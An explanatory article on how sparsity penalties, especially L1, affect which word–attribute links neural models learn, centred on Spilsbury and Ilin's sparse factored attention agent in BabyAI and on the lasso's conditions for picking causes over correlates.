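# Sparsity and the interpretability of word–concept associations in neural language models

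## What is a word–concept association, and how does a model get one wrong?

A neural language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Some models also take in images or the state of a simulated world and learn to act on instructions. Both kinds have to connect words with other things, such as "red" with a colour, "ball" with a shape and "Paris" with France. A word–concept association is a learned link between a word and an object, an attribute (a single property of an object, such as its colour or type) or another concept. The link can be strong or weak.

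A model learns word–concept links from examples, where a word occurs with both the concept it refers to and unrelated concepts that happen to be present. If most balls in the training data happen to be blue, a link from "ball" to blue helps the model nearly as often as a link from "ball" to the right shape. One proposed remedy is sparsity, which means training the model to keep a few links and set the rest to exactly zero. Its proponents hope that the remaining links will be the right ones. A person can also read and check a short list of links.

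### Embeddings, similarity and attention

A model stores each word as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that training adjusts. It compares two vectors by their dot product, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For (1, 2) and (3, 1), this gives 3 + 2 = 5. Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing* that the dot product is highest for similar vectors and zero for vectors at right angles. It also grows with the length of the vectors. Dividing by both lengths removes this bias and gives the cosine of the angle between them. If attributes also have embeddings, the dot product of the word "red" and the attribute red can measure the strength of their association.

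Dot products also produce the model's predictions. The model condenses the text so far into one vector and takes the dot product of that vector with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are called logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Softmax appears again in attention, the operation by which a model decides how much each part of its input should count. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, the inputs supply three sets of vectors: queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V). The output is

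Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key. Each query meets each key in a dot product, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

Suppose an agent in a room of coloured objects receives the instruction "go to the red ball", and a query from one object scores 2 against "red", 1 against "ball" and 0 against each other word. Softmax gives "red" a weight of 0.56 and "ball" 0.21. The words "go", "to" and "the" get 0.08 each, so almost a quarter of the weight falls on words that describe nothing in the room. Because no power of *e* is zero, ordinary attention never discards an input entirely. Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that gives most inputs a weight of exactly zero.

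### A wrong link that training does not catch

In a simple example, a room contains keys and balls, each either red or blue. The model scores each object by adding up the strengths of the links between the instruction's words and the object's attributes, then goes to the object with the highest score. During training it receives only two instructions, "go to the red key" and "go to the blue ball".

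The correct links join each word to its own attribute, with strength 1. The swapped links join "red" to keys, "key" to the colour red, "blue" to balls and "ball" to the colour blue. The scores are as follows.

| Instruction | Links | Red key | Blue ball | Red ball | Blue key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red key" (in training) | right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "red key" (in training) | swapped | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
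| "red ball" (new) | right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "red ball" (new) | swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two sets of links give every object the same score on the training instructions, so more training of the same kind can never reveal the difference between them. The new instruction does reveal it, because the agent with swapped links goes to a blue key when told to find a red ball.

Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of familiar words and attributes. Spilsbury and Ilin (2022) tested it in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, using a larger room of the same kind, an eight-by-eight grid with three types of object in six colours. They left six of the eighteen combinations out of training, including red ball, but every colour and type still appeared in other combinations. They worried that a model might learn "red ball" as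 one unit without learning what "red" and "ball" each mean.

Richer data like this rule out the swapped links, because a link from "red" to keys misleads the model whenever the target is a red box. Subtler errors are still possible. No training target is both red and a ball, so the model can keep all the right links and add a negative link of −1.5 between "red" and balls. This link does no harm during training, and even lowers the score of any red ball near a red key. But when the instruction is "red ball", it cuts the target's score from 2 to 0.5, and the agent picks a red key, which scores 1.

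Much larger networks show a similar gap. According to *Beyond Decodability*, vision models trained from scratch often contain features that a simple linear readout can recover, but may still fail on new combinations of those features. The linear structure that supports such combinations arose only when the training data were highly diverse. *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* studied small language models trained on synthetic commands, and measured how far the internal representation of an expression departs from a consistent combination of its parts. This measure strongly predicted performance on unfamiliar inputs (R² = 0.73).

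### Two meanings of "causal"

Researchers use "causal" in two senses and often conflate them. A feature is causal in the world if changing it changes the right answer. It is causal in the model if changing it inside the model changes the output, whether or not it affects the right answer. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. Changing a spurious feature inside the model can still change the output, in which case the feature is causal only in the model.

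*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of the word "Titanic" in film reviews. If a search engine mostly returns favourable reviews of famous films, the title will appear mostly in favourable reviews in the data. Replacing it with another title does not change the reviewer's opinion, so a model whose prediction changes with the title treats a spurious feature as causal.

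The strength of a correlation does not show whether a feature causes a behaviour or only predicts it. In an example from *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), a horizontal bar in an image makes some behaviour more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on it, but a hidden factor produces both the vertical bar and the behaviour. The vertical bar may well predict the behaviour better than the horizontal bar does.

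Two probabilities make the worldly sense more precise. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding a feature to an example without it would produce the label, and the probability of necessity is the chance that removing the feature would change the label. In Wang and Jordan's *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), a dog's face in a picture is a sufficient cause of the label "dog", but the grass around the animal is not. "Titanic" has zero sufficiency and zero necessity. The word "not" is harder to classify because deleting it often reverses the meaning of a sentence, but its presence alone does not determine the label. Joshi, Pan and He call any feature with low sufficiency spurious, including "not", which is a broader usage than the one above. They also found that removing such necessary features from a model's representations significantly hurt its performance. A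 method that keeps few associations must therefore keep those that matter only in combination with other features.

Measures of importance also differ in which sense they track. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. They then divided the credit for its predictions among the features with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The interventional version, which intervenes on the inputs, gave body mass index no credit because the model never used it. The correlational version, which follows correlations in the data, gave it some. Neither shows that a high body mass index causes death. Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for explaining to a loan applicant why a bank's model refused them, and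 the correlational version for a biologist looking for candidate genes.

Even a causal role in the model is hard to establish. Researchers usually test for one by copying part of the model's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can mislead. In its example, a model chooses "is" or "are" by grammatical number, and an added neuron registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Yet if a researcher intervenes along a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's number direction, swapping "man" for "woman" turns "is" into "are". The intervention picks up the signal from the gender neuron and writes part of it to the number direction, which determines the verb. Sutter and colleagues also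 found such features in pretrained models, in tests of syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

### Few links, therefore the right links

Spilsbury and Ilin state the hypothesis under test most plainly. They propose that sparse interactions between words and attributes lead a model to learn what the words correspond to rather than what merely correlates with them. The instruction-following agent they built on this principle did well on the held-out pairs.

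The most direct measure of sparsity is L0, the number of non-zero links. Gradient-based training cannot use L0 because it changes in whole-number jumps. Trying every subset of links soon becomes impossible, because n possible links have 2ⁿ subsets. The common substitute is the L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the links' absolute values to the training loss. An older alternative penalises the sum of their squares.

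A single link shows why L1 produces exact zeros. Let w be its strength and a the strength that would fit the data best. Without a penalty, training minimises ½(w − a)² and ends at w = a. An L1 penalty adds λ|w|, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. For positive w this term pushes towards zero with a constant force λ, however small w has become. The data pull the other way with a force of a − w, which can never exceed a. If a is smaller than λ the penalty wins all the way down, and w ends at exactly zero; otherwise w ends at a − λ. A squared penalty, ½λw², pushes with a force of λw, which fades as w shrinks. The balance lies at a/(1 + λ), and this is zero only if a is zero. With λ = 0.5 the results are:

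| Best fit to the data (a) | Squared penalty | L1 penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Note that L1 also shrinks the links it keeps, whereas L0 leaves them at full strength.

In the room of keys and balls, the L1 penalty is 4 for the right links and 5.5 for the right links plus the negative one, so it favours dropping the incorrect negative link. But the penalty is also 4 for the swapped links, which are as sparse as the right ones, so only more data or assumptions can distinguish between them.

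### Associations in large language models

Links of this kind also occur outside toy examples. In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of related predictions in Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", replaced X with 10,000 different words, and recorded the logits. They used half of the resulting pairs to fit a linear map, a table of weights W plus a constant, from the city logits to the country logits, and the other half to check how well the map's output correlated with the real country logits. They used 111 prompts in all, covering personal attributes, translations, similes and arithmetic.

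The correlation was 0.89 for city and country and 0.55 for chief executive and company. The weights in W can be read as associations, but many are wrong. Only 42% of cities had their strongest weight on the right country. Indianapolis, for example, had a weight of 0.15 on India and −0.05 on the USA, presumably because its name looks like India's.

Because W is fitted from outside the model, it does not by itself show that the model uses these links. Stronger evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model on new facts of one kind and looked for changes in its answers about a related kind. After the model learned which city someone lives in, it also gave the matching country in 53.7% of cases, against 0.78% by chance. The answers to "X+1=" and "X+2=" correlated at 0.93, but W mostly mapped each number to itself. A model that learned that X+1 is 5 therefore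 tended to answer 5 for X+2 as well, and it never gave the correct answer. Wrong weights also caused errors about places, despite a high correlation. After learning that someone lives in Indianapolis, the model placed them in India. New knowledge spread correctly only where the correlation was high and the weights matched the facts.

The embeddings seem to hold much of the word–concept association. Peng and colleagues replaced the model's deep layers with one small network, kept the embeddings, and still saw 97.7% generalisation from cities to countries. The figure fell to 22.7% when they reassigned the countries to the wrong cities. The researchers offer no theory of how the correlations form and did not systematically study which training data produce them.

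*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports a related link between linearity and false statements. Across 15 relations, the better a linear map captured a relation, the more often the four models tested invented an answer instead of declining to give one (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84).

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, also tested associations with no basis in the world. They trained five language models on invented people, pairing the country where each person lives with a programming language, or a sport with a style of music. The training data gave both facts for a fifth of the people and only one for the rest. The models tended to supply the missing fact by the same pattern, though less reliably than for real pairs of city and language, and as few as four examples of a pairing could be enough. In a simplified one-layer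 model, Huang and colleagues trace this to gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which favours solutions with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values and is the matrix counterpart of the L1 penalty. In that model, this bias towards simple solutions makes associations, including accidental ones, extend readily to new cases.

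## How does a penalty on word–attribute links work, and what did it achieve?

Spilsbury and Ilin tested their hypothesis in BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows short written instructions. The task has 36 instructions, each consisting of "go to", then "a" or "the", then a colour and a type of object. The agent moves through the grid until it faces an object, then signals that it is done. If it signals in front of the wrong object, it fails at once. Without this rule, an agent could ignore the instruction and visit every object in turn.

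The six combinations that never served as training targets include one of each colour:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Purple | Grey | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | held out | training | training | held out | training | training |
| Box | training | held out | training | training | held out | training |
| Key | training | training | held out | training | training | held out |

The restriction applied only to targets, so a red ball could still appear in the background while the agent looked for a blue box. A scripted expert supplied 10,000 demonstrations of each instruction, all taking an optimal route to the target.

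### How the model scores an object

BabyAI describes the grid in numbers rather than pixels. Each cell has one number for the type of object in it and another for its colour, with a third for anything the agent is carrying. This is a factored representation, meaning that each attribute has its own part of the description. Spilsbury and Ilin's model has an embedding of 32 numbers for each colour, type and word, and it keeps the representation factored by never merging an object's colour and type into a single vector.

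To score a cell, the model takes the cosine between the cell's colour and every word of the instruction, and adds the results. A function called the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The model does the same for the cell's type and multiplies the values together. For a cell c and an instruction g, the score is

S(c, g) = ∏ₐ σ(α Σ_w cos(cₐ, w) + β),

where a runs over the attributes and w over the words. Training also sets the numbers α and β, which apply to every attribute alike. They determine where the sigmoid switches from near 0 to near 1, and how sharply.

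Suppose α is 10, β is −5, and every word has a cosine of 1 with its own attribute and 0 with all the others. For "go to the red ball", a matching attribute gets σ(5) = 0.993 and a non-matching one gets σ(−5) = 0.007. The red ball then scores 0.99, a red key 0.007 and a blue key 0.00004. When the model added link strengths in the earlier room of keys and balls, the red key got half the score of the red ball. With multiplication, an object has to match in both colour and type to score highly.

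### A penalty on the whole table

This formula allows a link between "red" and balls. To discourage such links, Spilsbury and Ilin put the cosines between all words and all attributes into one table and apply an L1 penalty to every entry. The instructions contain 13 different words and there are nine attributes (colours and types), so the table has 117 entries. Nine of them should be large and the other 108 should be zero.

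A penalty on the table pushes every entry towards zero at every training step, even for a word and an attribute that never occur together. Spilsbury and Ilin describe this as an assumption that unseen pairs are unrelated. A penalty on the scores S would act only on objects that appear in the examples, and most strongly on the common ones.

The assumption helps with the negative link between "red" and balls from the earlier example. The training examples never push this link back up, but the penalty does. If the link is −0.5, the type value of a ball under the instruction "go to the red ball" falls from σ(5) = 0.993 to σ(0) = 0.5, which lowers the red ball's score.

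### Why "box" became linked to blue

When Spilsbury and Ilin trained the same model without the penalty, it confused "box" with the colours yellow and blue. They do not trace the source of the confusion, but it may have come from correlations in the training data, which can be calculated from their list of held-out pairs. Boxes are training targets in four colours (red, blue, purple and yellow), while only two of all 12 training combinations are blue. The word "box" therefore raises the chance that the target is blue from 17% to 25%, a correlation of 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. "Box" never occurs with a green target, and that correlation is −0.32.

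By the same count, red and purple correlate with "box" as strongly as blue and yellow do. The count therefore explains why a confusion of this kind can arise, but not why blue and yellow stood out. Chance probably played a part. Spilsbury and Ilin found that the link between "box" and blue varied widely with the starting values and the amount of data. Two random vectors of 32 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.18, positive or negative, so a new model contains many weak links that training has to remove.

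A simplified model shows what the penalty does to such a link. Suppose a linear model predicts whether the target is blue from the presence of the words "blue" and "box", with all quantities on the same standard scale. Both links start at zero, and training at first pushes the "box" link upwards 0.16 times as strongly as the "blue" link, so the wrong link begins to grow. Once the "blue" link reaches its full strength, it fully predicts the answer, and nothing supports the "box" link any more. With unlimited training, the "box" link would fade away even without a penalty, but a network that stops training earlier can keep it.

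Adding an L1 penalty of strength λ, with λ less than 1, makes the "blue" link settle at 1 − λ, slightly short of a perfect fit. The remaining error pulls the "box" link away from zero with a force of 0.16λ, while the penalty pushes it back with a force of λ. The penalty is stronger for any such λ, so the "box" link ends at exactly zero.

This was a fairly easy case for the penalty because the correlation is weak and every instruction contains the colour word that accounts for it. A harder test would be a feature that happened to track the right answer almost as closely as the true cause. Whether L1 would eliminate that feature depends on how the features correlate with one another.

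### Finding the target without labels

The demonstrations record what the expert saw and did, but not which cell held the target. When Spilsbury and Ilin trained the whole agent at once, the results depended heavily on the random starting values. They therefore trained the scoring module separately, relying on the expert always facing the target at the end of a demonstration. For example, in the last frame of every demonstration of "go to the red key", there is a red key in front of the agent.

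A second network, called the mask, looks at a frame s and spreads a total weight of 1 over its cells. Ideally it puts all the weight on the cell that the agent is facing. A discriminator then multiplies the mask M by the scores, cell by cell, and adds the results:

D(s, g) = Σ M(s) · S(s, g).

If the mask selects the right cell, D is the score of the object in front of the agent. This score is high if the agent has reached the target of instruction g and low otherwise.

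Each round of training starts with two different instructions, such as "go to the red key" and "go to the blue box". The program draws two final frames from demonstrations of the first and one from a demonstration of the second. Given the instruction "go to the red key", the discriminator should return 1 for a frame that shows the agent at a red key and 0 for the frame that shows it at a blue box. Occasionally the program replaces the second instruction's frame with one from the middle of a demonstration, so that the discriminator is also trained on frames in which the agent has not reached any target.

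When the discriminator is wrong, the error may come from the mask or from the word–attribute links. To separate the two, Spilsbury and Ilin add a second training signal for the mask alone. It compares the cells that the mask selects in two frames. Their contents should match if both frames come from the same instruction and differ otherwise. This signal is somewhat noisy because the program treats "go to a red key" and "go to the red key" as different instructions, even though the target is the same.

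The finished scoring module produces a map of the grid with a high value at the target, so the planner that uses it does not have to learn what any word means. The planner spreads this value outwards from cell to cell, using a learned estimate of how well each cell passes it on, and another network then chooses the next action.

### What factoring and the penalty each contributed

Spilsbury and Ilin compared five versions of the scoring module. FiLM is an image-processing network in which the instruction rescales the internal features. The Transformer, the standard architecture, uses several layers of attention and can mix all words and attributes freely. The other three versions use the simple cosine scoring. One keeps the attributes apart, one adds the penalty, and one does both.

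The measure is a soft F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the map's total score that falls on target cells, and recall is the average score of those cells. If a map has a score of 0.9 on a single target cell and a total of 0.3 across the other cells, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 score is 0.82.

| Scoring module | Keeps attributes apart | L1 penalty | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
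|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | no | no | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | no | no | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Sparse attention | no | yes | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Factored attention | yes | no | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Sparse factored attention | yes | yes | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The figures are averages over the middle half of the results from different starting values, amounts of data and saved versions of each model. Spilsbury and Ilin chose the saved versions by their scores on familiar combinations, so the new combinations did not affect the choice.

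The penalty on its own failed almost completely on new combinations. In that version, the model joins an object's colour and type into one vector, and the penalty acts on the similarity between each word and each whole object. No training target is a blue key, so nothing raises the similarity between "blue" and a blue key, while the penalty keeps lowering it. In the learned similarities, both "blue" and "key" had little connection with a blue key.

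In the factored version, the table has separate rows for blue and for keys, rather than a single row for blue keys. Blue balls and blue boxes provide evidence for the blue row, and keys of four other colours provide evidence for the keys row. The assumption that unseen pairs are unrelated is correct for "red" and balls but wrong for "blue" and blue keys. The penalty therefore works only if it acts on the units that the words describe.

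Factoring made a larger difference than the penalty. It raised the score on new combinations from 0.069 to 0.951 when the penalty was in place, while adding the penalty to the factored version raised that score from 0.739 to 0.951. The penalty also raised the score on familiar combinations from 0.891 to 0.951, perhaps because it removed links that had been adding noise there too. The comparison omits cosine scoring with neither factoring nor a penalty, so one cannot tell how much of the sparse, unfactored version's failure comes from the penalty and how much from joining the attributes.

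The Transformer is still the best module on familiar combinations. Sparse factored attention scores about 0.05 lower on these but about 0.15 higher on new ones. Its score is the same in both columns, so the novelty of a combination does not explain why it falls short of 1.

The penalty also made the learned table easier to read. With it, each word had an almost perfect link to its own attribute, the other entries were zero, and the runs hardly differed. Without it, these links were weaker on average and varied between runs. The scoring module's only parameters are the embeddings, α and β, so the table fully describes how the module matches words to objects. Unlike the table that Peng and colleagues fitted to Llama 3 from outside, it directly shows each link's causal role in the model. The planner has no such table, but it only has to reach a cell that the scoring module has already chosen.

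### How many demonstrations the agent needed

Spilsbury and Ilin also ran complete agents in the simulator and counted how often they succeeded within 64 steps. They compared their agent with a Transformer and with a FiLM network that reads the instruction one word at a time. All the agents learned by imitating the expert, with ten random starts for each amount of data.

Their agent needed about 50 demonstrations per instruction to match the other two agents' best performance on familiar targets, which typically took them 2,500. It did about as well on new combinations as on familiar targets. The other two did worse on new combinations, though the Transformer recovered much of its performance when it had many demonstrations.

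Part of this advantage comes from the planner rather than from sparsity. When Spilsbury and Ilin replaced the planner with an ordinary convolutional network, the agent still learned from few demonstrations but performed worse. They did not test a complete agent with factored attention and no penalty, so the experiment shows that the whole design needs far fewer demonstrations, but not how much of that reduction is due to the penalty.

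The comparison also counts only demonstrations, not computation. Before the agent learned to act, its scoring module trained for 200,000 steps of 1,024 examples each. All the agents then trained by imitation for 70,000 steps of 32 examples each. Spilsbury and Ilin acknowledge that their method needs large batches to work, and that they used their own judgement to decide when to stop training.

### Do models need the penalty?

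A model can handle new combinations of colour and shape without a sparsity penalty. In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) built a task in which a model has to find the object in a six-by-six grid that matches a phrase such as "red cylinder". Their model, with a single layer of ordinary softmax attention, reached 100% on combinations it had not seen in training.

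Sikarwar and colleagues could work out how the model did this because it was simple. The score of each cell is roughly a constant plus one term for each word in the phrase, and a term is large only if the word matches one of the object's attributes. For the phrase "red cylinder", a red cylinder gets two large terms, a red circle or a blue cylinder gets one, and a green square gets none. This is the same additive scoring as in the room of keys and balls, and it is enough here because the model only has to pick the highest-scoring cell.

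Sikarwar and colleagues gave their model sparse input, although its attention was not sparse. The input used fixed embeddings with a separate position for each colour and each shape, so the model did not have to learn that objects have colours and shapes. They also trained it on 90,000 examples. Their result agrees with the comparison of scoring modules above, in which separate attributes mattered more than the penalty.

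Sikarwar and colleagues' model failed at first on one held-out combination, the green square. Green squares had appeared in the training grids, but only as background objects, never as the target. The model handled red circles well, although they had not appeared in training at all. Sikarwar and colleagues suspected that the model had learned that green squares are never the target. When they cut the number of green squares in the background by about 75% and retrained the model, its accuracy rose to 100%.

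This is the same kind of error as the negative link between "red" and balls. Sikarwar and colleagues removed it by changing the data, but that requires knowing which combination will cause trouble. Spilsbury and Ilin rely on the penalty, which does not require that knowledge but does need a table of links to act on.

*A Minimal Model for Compositional Generalization on gSCAN* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) is the closest independent test of the sparsity idea. gSCAN is a benchmark set in a grid world, with instructions that include verbs and adverbs, such as "pull the small red square while spinning". The model has about 50,000 adjustable parameters, around 60 times fewer than earlier models for the task. Its sparsity has two sources. Its attention selects exactly one cell of the grid, and its weight decay, a form of the squared penalty, shrinks weights without zeroing them. The model does not use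 an L1 penalty on word links.

Hein and Diepold removed these parts one at a time. They measured accuracy on red squares, which were never targets in training, and on the held-out pairing of "pull" with "while spinning":

| Model | Red squares as targets | "Pull" with "while spinning" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Without weight decay | 95.9% | 39.5% |
| With attention spread over all cells | 78.6% | 65.5% |

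In a separate test with four colour–shape pairs held out as targets, the full model reached 98.7%. Selecting a single cell also reduced the data the model needed, and it reached about 90% on red squares with only 1% of the training set. The full model could do all its tasks with 13 of the 100 units in its last hidden layer, while a model without weight decay depended on almost all of them.

But in the experiments above, the model received feedback during training on whether it had attended to the target. Without this feedback, accuracy on red squares fell to 70.0% and varied a great deal between runs. The model often attended to the agent's cell instead, and was wrong 66.5% of the time when it did. Hein and Diepold point out that the agent and the target share a cell in about 18% of cases, which may be why the model came to rely on the agent's position. The model therefore relied on a spurious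 feature even though it attended to only one input, which is the sparsest attention possible.

Sparsity did not solve the problem of missing combinations either. In another test, the training instructions had never used the word "yellow" for a yellow square. About half of the runs scored between 90% and 99%, and the rest between 35% and 55%. More training data lowered average accuracy, from 81.6% with a tenth of the training set to 73.5% with all of it. The models nearly always chose a square, but often one of the wrong colour. Hein and Diepold conclude that the models had overfitted to the absence of yellow squares.

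The number of missing combinations also matters. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators on pairs of attributes. With four shapes and eight colours, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 38.4% when the training data covered a quarter of the pairs to 100% when it covered three quarters. The number of missing pairs affected accuracy more than which pairs were missing, and accuracy levelled off once each shape had appeared in about six colours. Spilsbury and Ilin's training targets cover two thirds of the pairs, with four colours for each type. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a penalty that works at this level of coverage might not work with far fewer combinations. Spilsbury and Ilin reported results for one split and expected others of the same kind to give similar results.

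Later researchers applied related penalties inside the attention mechanism. *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* (2025) replaces softmax with soft-thresholding, which shrinks every value and removes the small ones, as the L1 penalty did in the earlier single-link example. In a thesis at TU Delft, Ebersberger added an L1 penalty and a threshold to the attention of a Transformer that predicts what happens next in Minigrid, the platform underlying BabyAI. The model's predictions were more accurate and varied less between random starts, especially when data was scarce. Both methods make attention sparse, but neither penalises a table of links between words and attributes.

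### What the grid world makes easy

Spilsbury and Ilin call their assumptions very strong. The agent sees the whole grid, whereas BabyAI normally shows only part of it. The planner can rely on every action leaving the agent in the same cell or moving it to a neighbouring one. Most importantly, the input already separates colour from type. Natural images are high-dimensional and mix an object's attributes together, as Sikarwar and colleagues note when discussing their own, similar encoding.

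A version for photographs would first have to separate the attributes and then track which ones belong to the same object. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) shows why this is difficult. It found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, represents objects largely by their separate features. Two objects that share a colour therefore have partly similar representations. When both are in view, the shared parts interfere in the attention mechanism, and the model can assign a feature to the wrong object. BabyAI avoids the problem because an object's colour and type are always in the same cell.

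Separate inputs may not be enough either, if later layers mix them again. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) trained networks to draw a spot at a given horizontal and vertical position. The networks received the two coordinates as separate inputs, and the training data left out one region of the image. For positions in that region, the networks drew several spots instead of one, however the coordinates were encoded. The deeper layers seemed either to recombine the coordinates or to rely on memorised local patterns. The scoring module in BabyAI has no deeper layers where this could happen, because each attribute goes straight from its embedding to the final multiplication.

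This simplicity limits the language that the module can handle. It adds up the words regardless of their order. Given "the red ball and the blue key", it would score a red key as highly as either named object, because the instruction contains both "red" and "key". Spilsbury and Ilin say their method does not work for compound goals. The module also scores each cell on its own, so it cannot find "the small ball" if "small" means smaller than the other balls on the grid. Sikarwar and colleagues' attention layer, which could use information from the whole grid, did learn relative size.

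The table also works best when each word has one meaning. Spilsbury and Ilin suggest that their method may suit analytic languages better than synthetic ones. An analytic language expresses most information through separate words, as English largely does, while a synthetic one such as Finnish puts much of it into word endings. Even in English, "not" has no attribute of its own. In "not the red ball", it would have to reverse the effect of "red", which a sum of independent links cannot do.

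The method appears to have no published replication and no extension to raw images or unrestricted language. Its inventors have since worked on a different approach. In *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) list sparsity among the existing remedies but do not use the penalty. They note that Transformers can already handle new combinations in the input, such as a red square as a target. They focus on new combinations in the output, where the agent must produce a sequence of actions unlike any in its training data.

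Their agent invents similar instructions for its current grid, solves them with a first model, and passes the results to a second model as worked examples. They also used a language model to rewrite the gSCAN instructions in more natural English, which increased the vocabulary from 18 words to 859, and the method still worked. A table linking every word to every attribute would then be almost 50 times as large, and many of the new words would be synonyms or have no matching attribute. Nobody seems to have tested whether an L1 penalty would still find the right links in such a table.

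## When does the sparsest fit pick the cause and not a correlate?

In the grid world, the L1 penalty removed the weak link between "box" and blue because the colour word already accounted for the whole correlation. For a simpler setting, statisticians have worked out when such a penalty succeeds. In that setting, the features are already listed and measured, and the outcome is a weighted sum of some of them plus noise.

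The L1 penalty gives a method called the lasso in this setting. Given the outcomes Y and a table X with one column per feature, the lasso chooses the weights β that minimise

‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁.

The first term is the sum of squared prediction errors, and the second is the L1 penalty on the weights. Ideally, the features that keep a non-zero weight are the ones that generated the outcome. These are the causal features if the table includes every cause and the noise is unrelated to all the features.

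### How closely a correlate may resemble the causes

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that success depends almost entirely on one condition. Put all features on the same scale. Let C₁₁ hold the correlations among the causes, C₂₁ the correlations between the other features and the causes, and sign(β₁) a +1 or −1 for each cause, depending on whether it raises or lowers the outcome. The irrepresentable condition is that every entry of

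|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)|

is less than 1. In words, reconstruct a spurious feature as well as possible from a weighted sum of the causes. Then add up the weights, reversing the sign of the weight for any cause that lowers the outcome. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

If the condition holds by some margin, and λ grows at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the probability that the lasso finds exactly the right features approaches 1. If the total for any spurious feature is above 1 or below −1, no choice of λ makes that probability approach 1.

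This happens because the lasso shrinks the weights of the causes it keeps, which leaves part of their effect unexplained. A spurious feature that correlates with the causes also correlates with this unexplained part, which pulls the feature's weight away from zero. The pull equals λ times the total above, and the penalty opposes it with a force of λ. Changing λ scales both forces equally.

Suppose two uncorrelated causes, x₁ and x₂, each raise the outcome with weight 1, and a spurious feature s has correlation ρ with each. The best reconstruction of s gives each cause a weight of ρ, so the condition requires 2ρ < 1. It holds at ρ = 0.4 and fails at ρ = 0.6. The table shows the lasso's weights with unlimited, noise-free data. As in the earlier single-link example, the lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights.

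| λ | Each cause (ρ = 0.4) | s (ρ = 0.4) | Each cause (ρ = 0.6) | s (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At ρ = 0.6 and λ = 1, the lasso keeps the spurious feature s and drops both causes. Lowering λ adds the causes to the fit, but s drops out only when λ is zero, which removes the penalty. More data cannot help, because these results already assume unlimited data.

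The directions of the effects also matter. If x₂ lowered the outcome, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the lasso could drop s. Zhao and Yu showed this with 1,000 simulated samples and a third feature in which each cause had a weight of ⅔. The lasso selected the third feature first and never removed it when the true effects were 2 and 3, but it removed the feature at a suitable penalty when they were −2 and 3.

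With a single cause, the condition fails only if the correlation is perfect. Given enough data and an accurate measurement of the cause, the lasso could eliminate even a feature whose correlation with the cause is 0.95. Separating several causes from a spurious feature is harder, because the feature can correlate a little with each of them. With q causes, the lasso is certain to succeed in the long run if all correlations are below 1/(2q − 1), which is 0.33 for two causes and 0.05 for ten.

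To see how restrictive the condition is, Zhao and Yu generated random correlation matrices. With 1 relevant feature out of 8, the condition always held. With 4 out of 32, it held for 83.1% of the matrices, but with 16 out of 32, it held for only 1.3%. With 32 out of 256, it held for 19.5%.

The lasso's mistakes may do little harm even when the condition fails. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, showed that under weaker assumptions the lasso very probably keeps all the important features, and that any others it keeps have very small weights. In the last row of the table, for example, a researcher could discard s by ignoring all weights below 0.05.

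An L0 penalty would also solve this case, because it does not shrink the causes' coefficients and so leaves nothing for s to explain. In the example with ρ = 0.6, it selects exactly the two causes as long as the penalty per feature is below 0.28. Zhao and Yu discuss running the lasso first and then searching only among the features it keeps, which avoids searching every subset.

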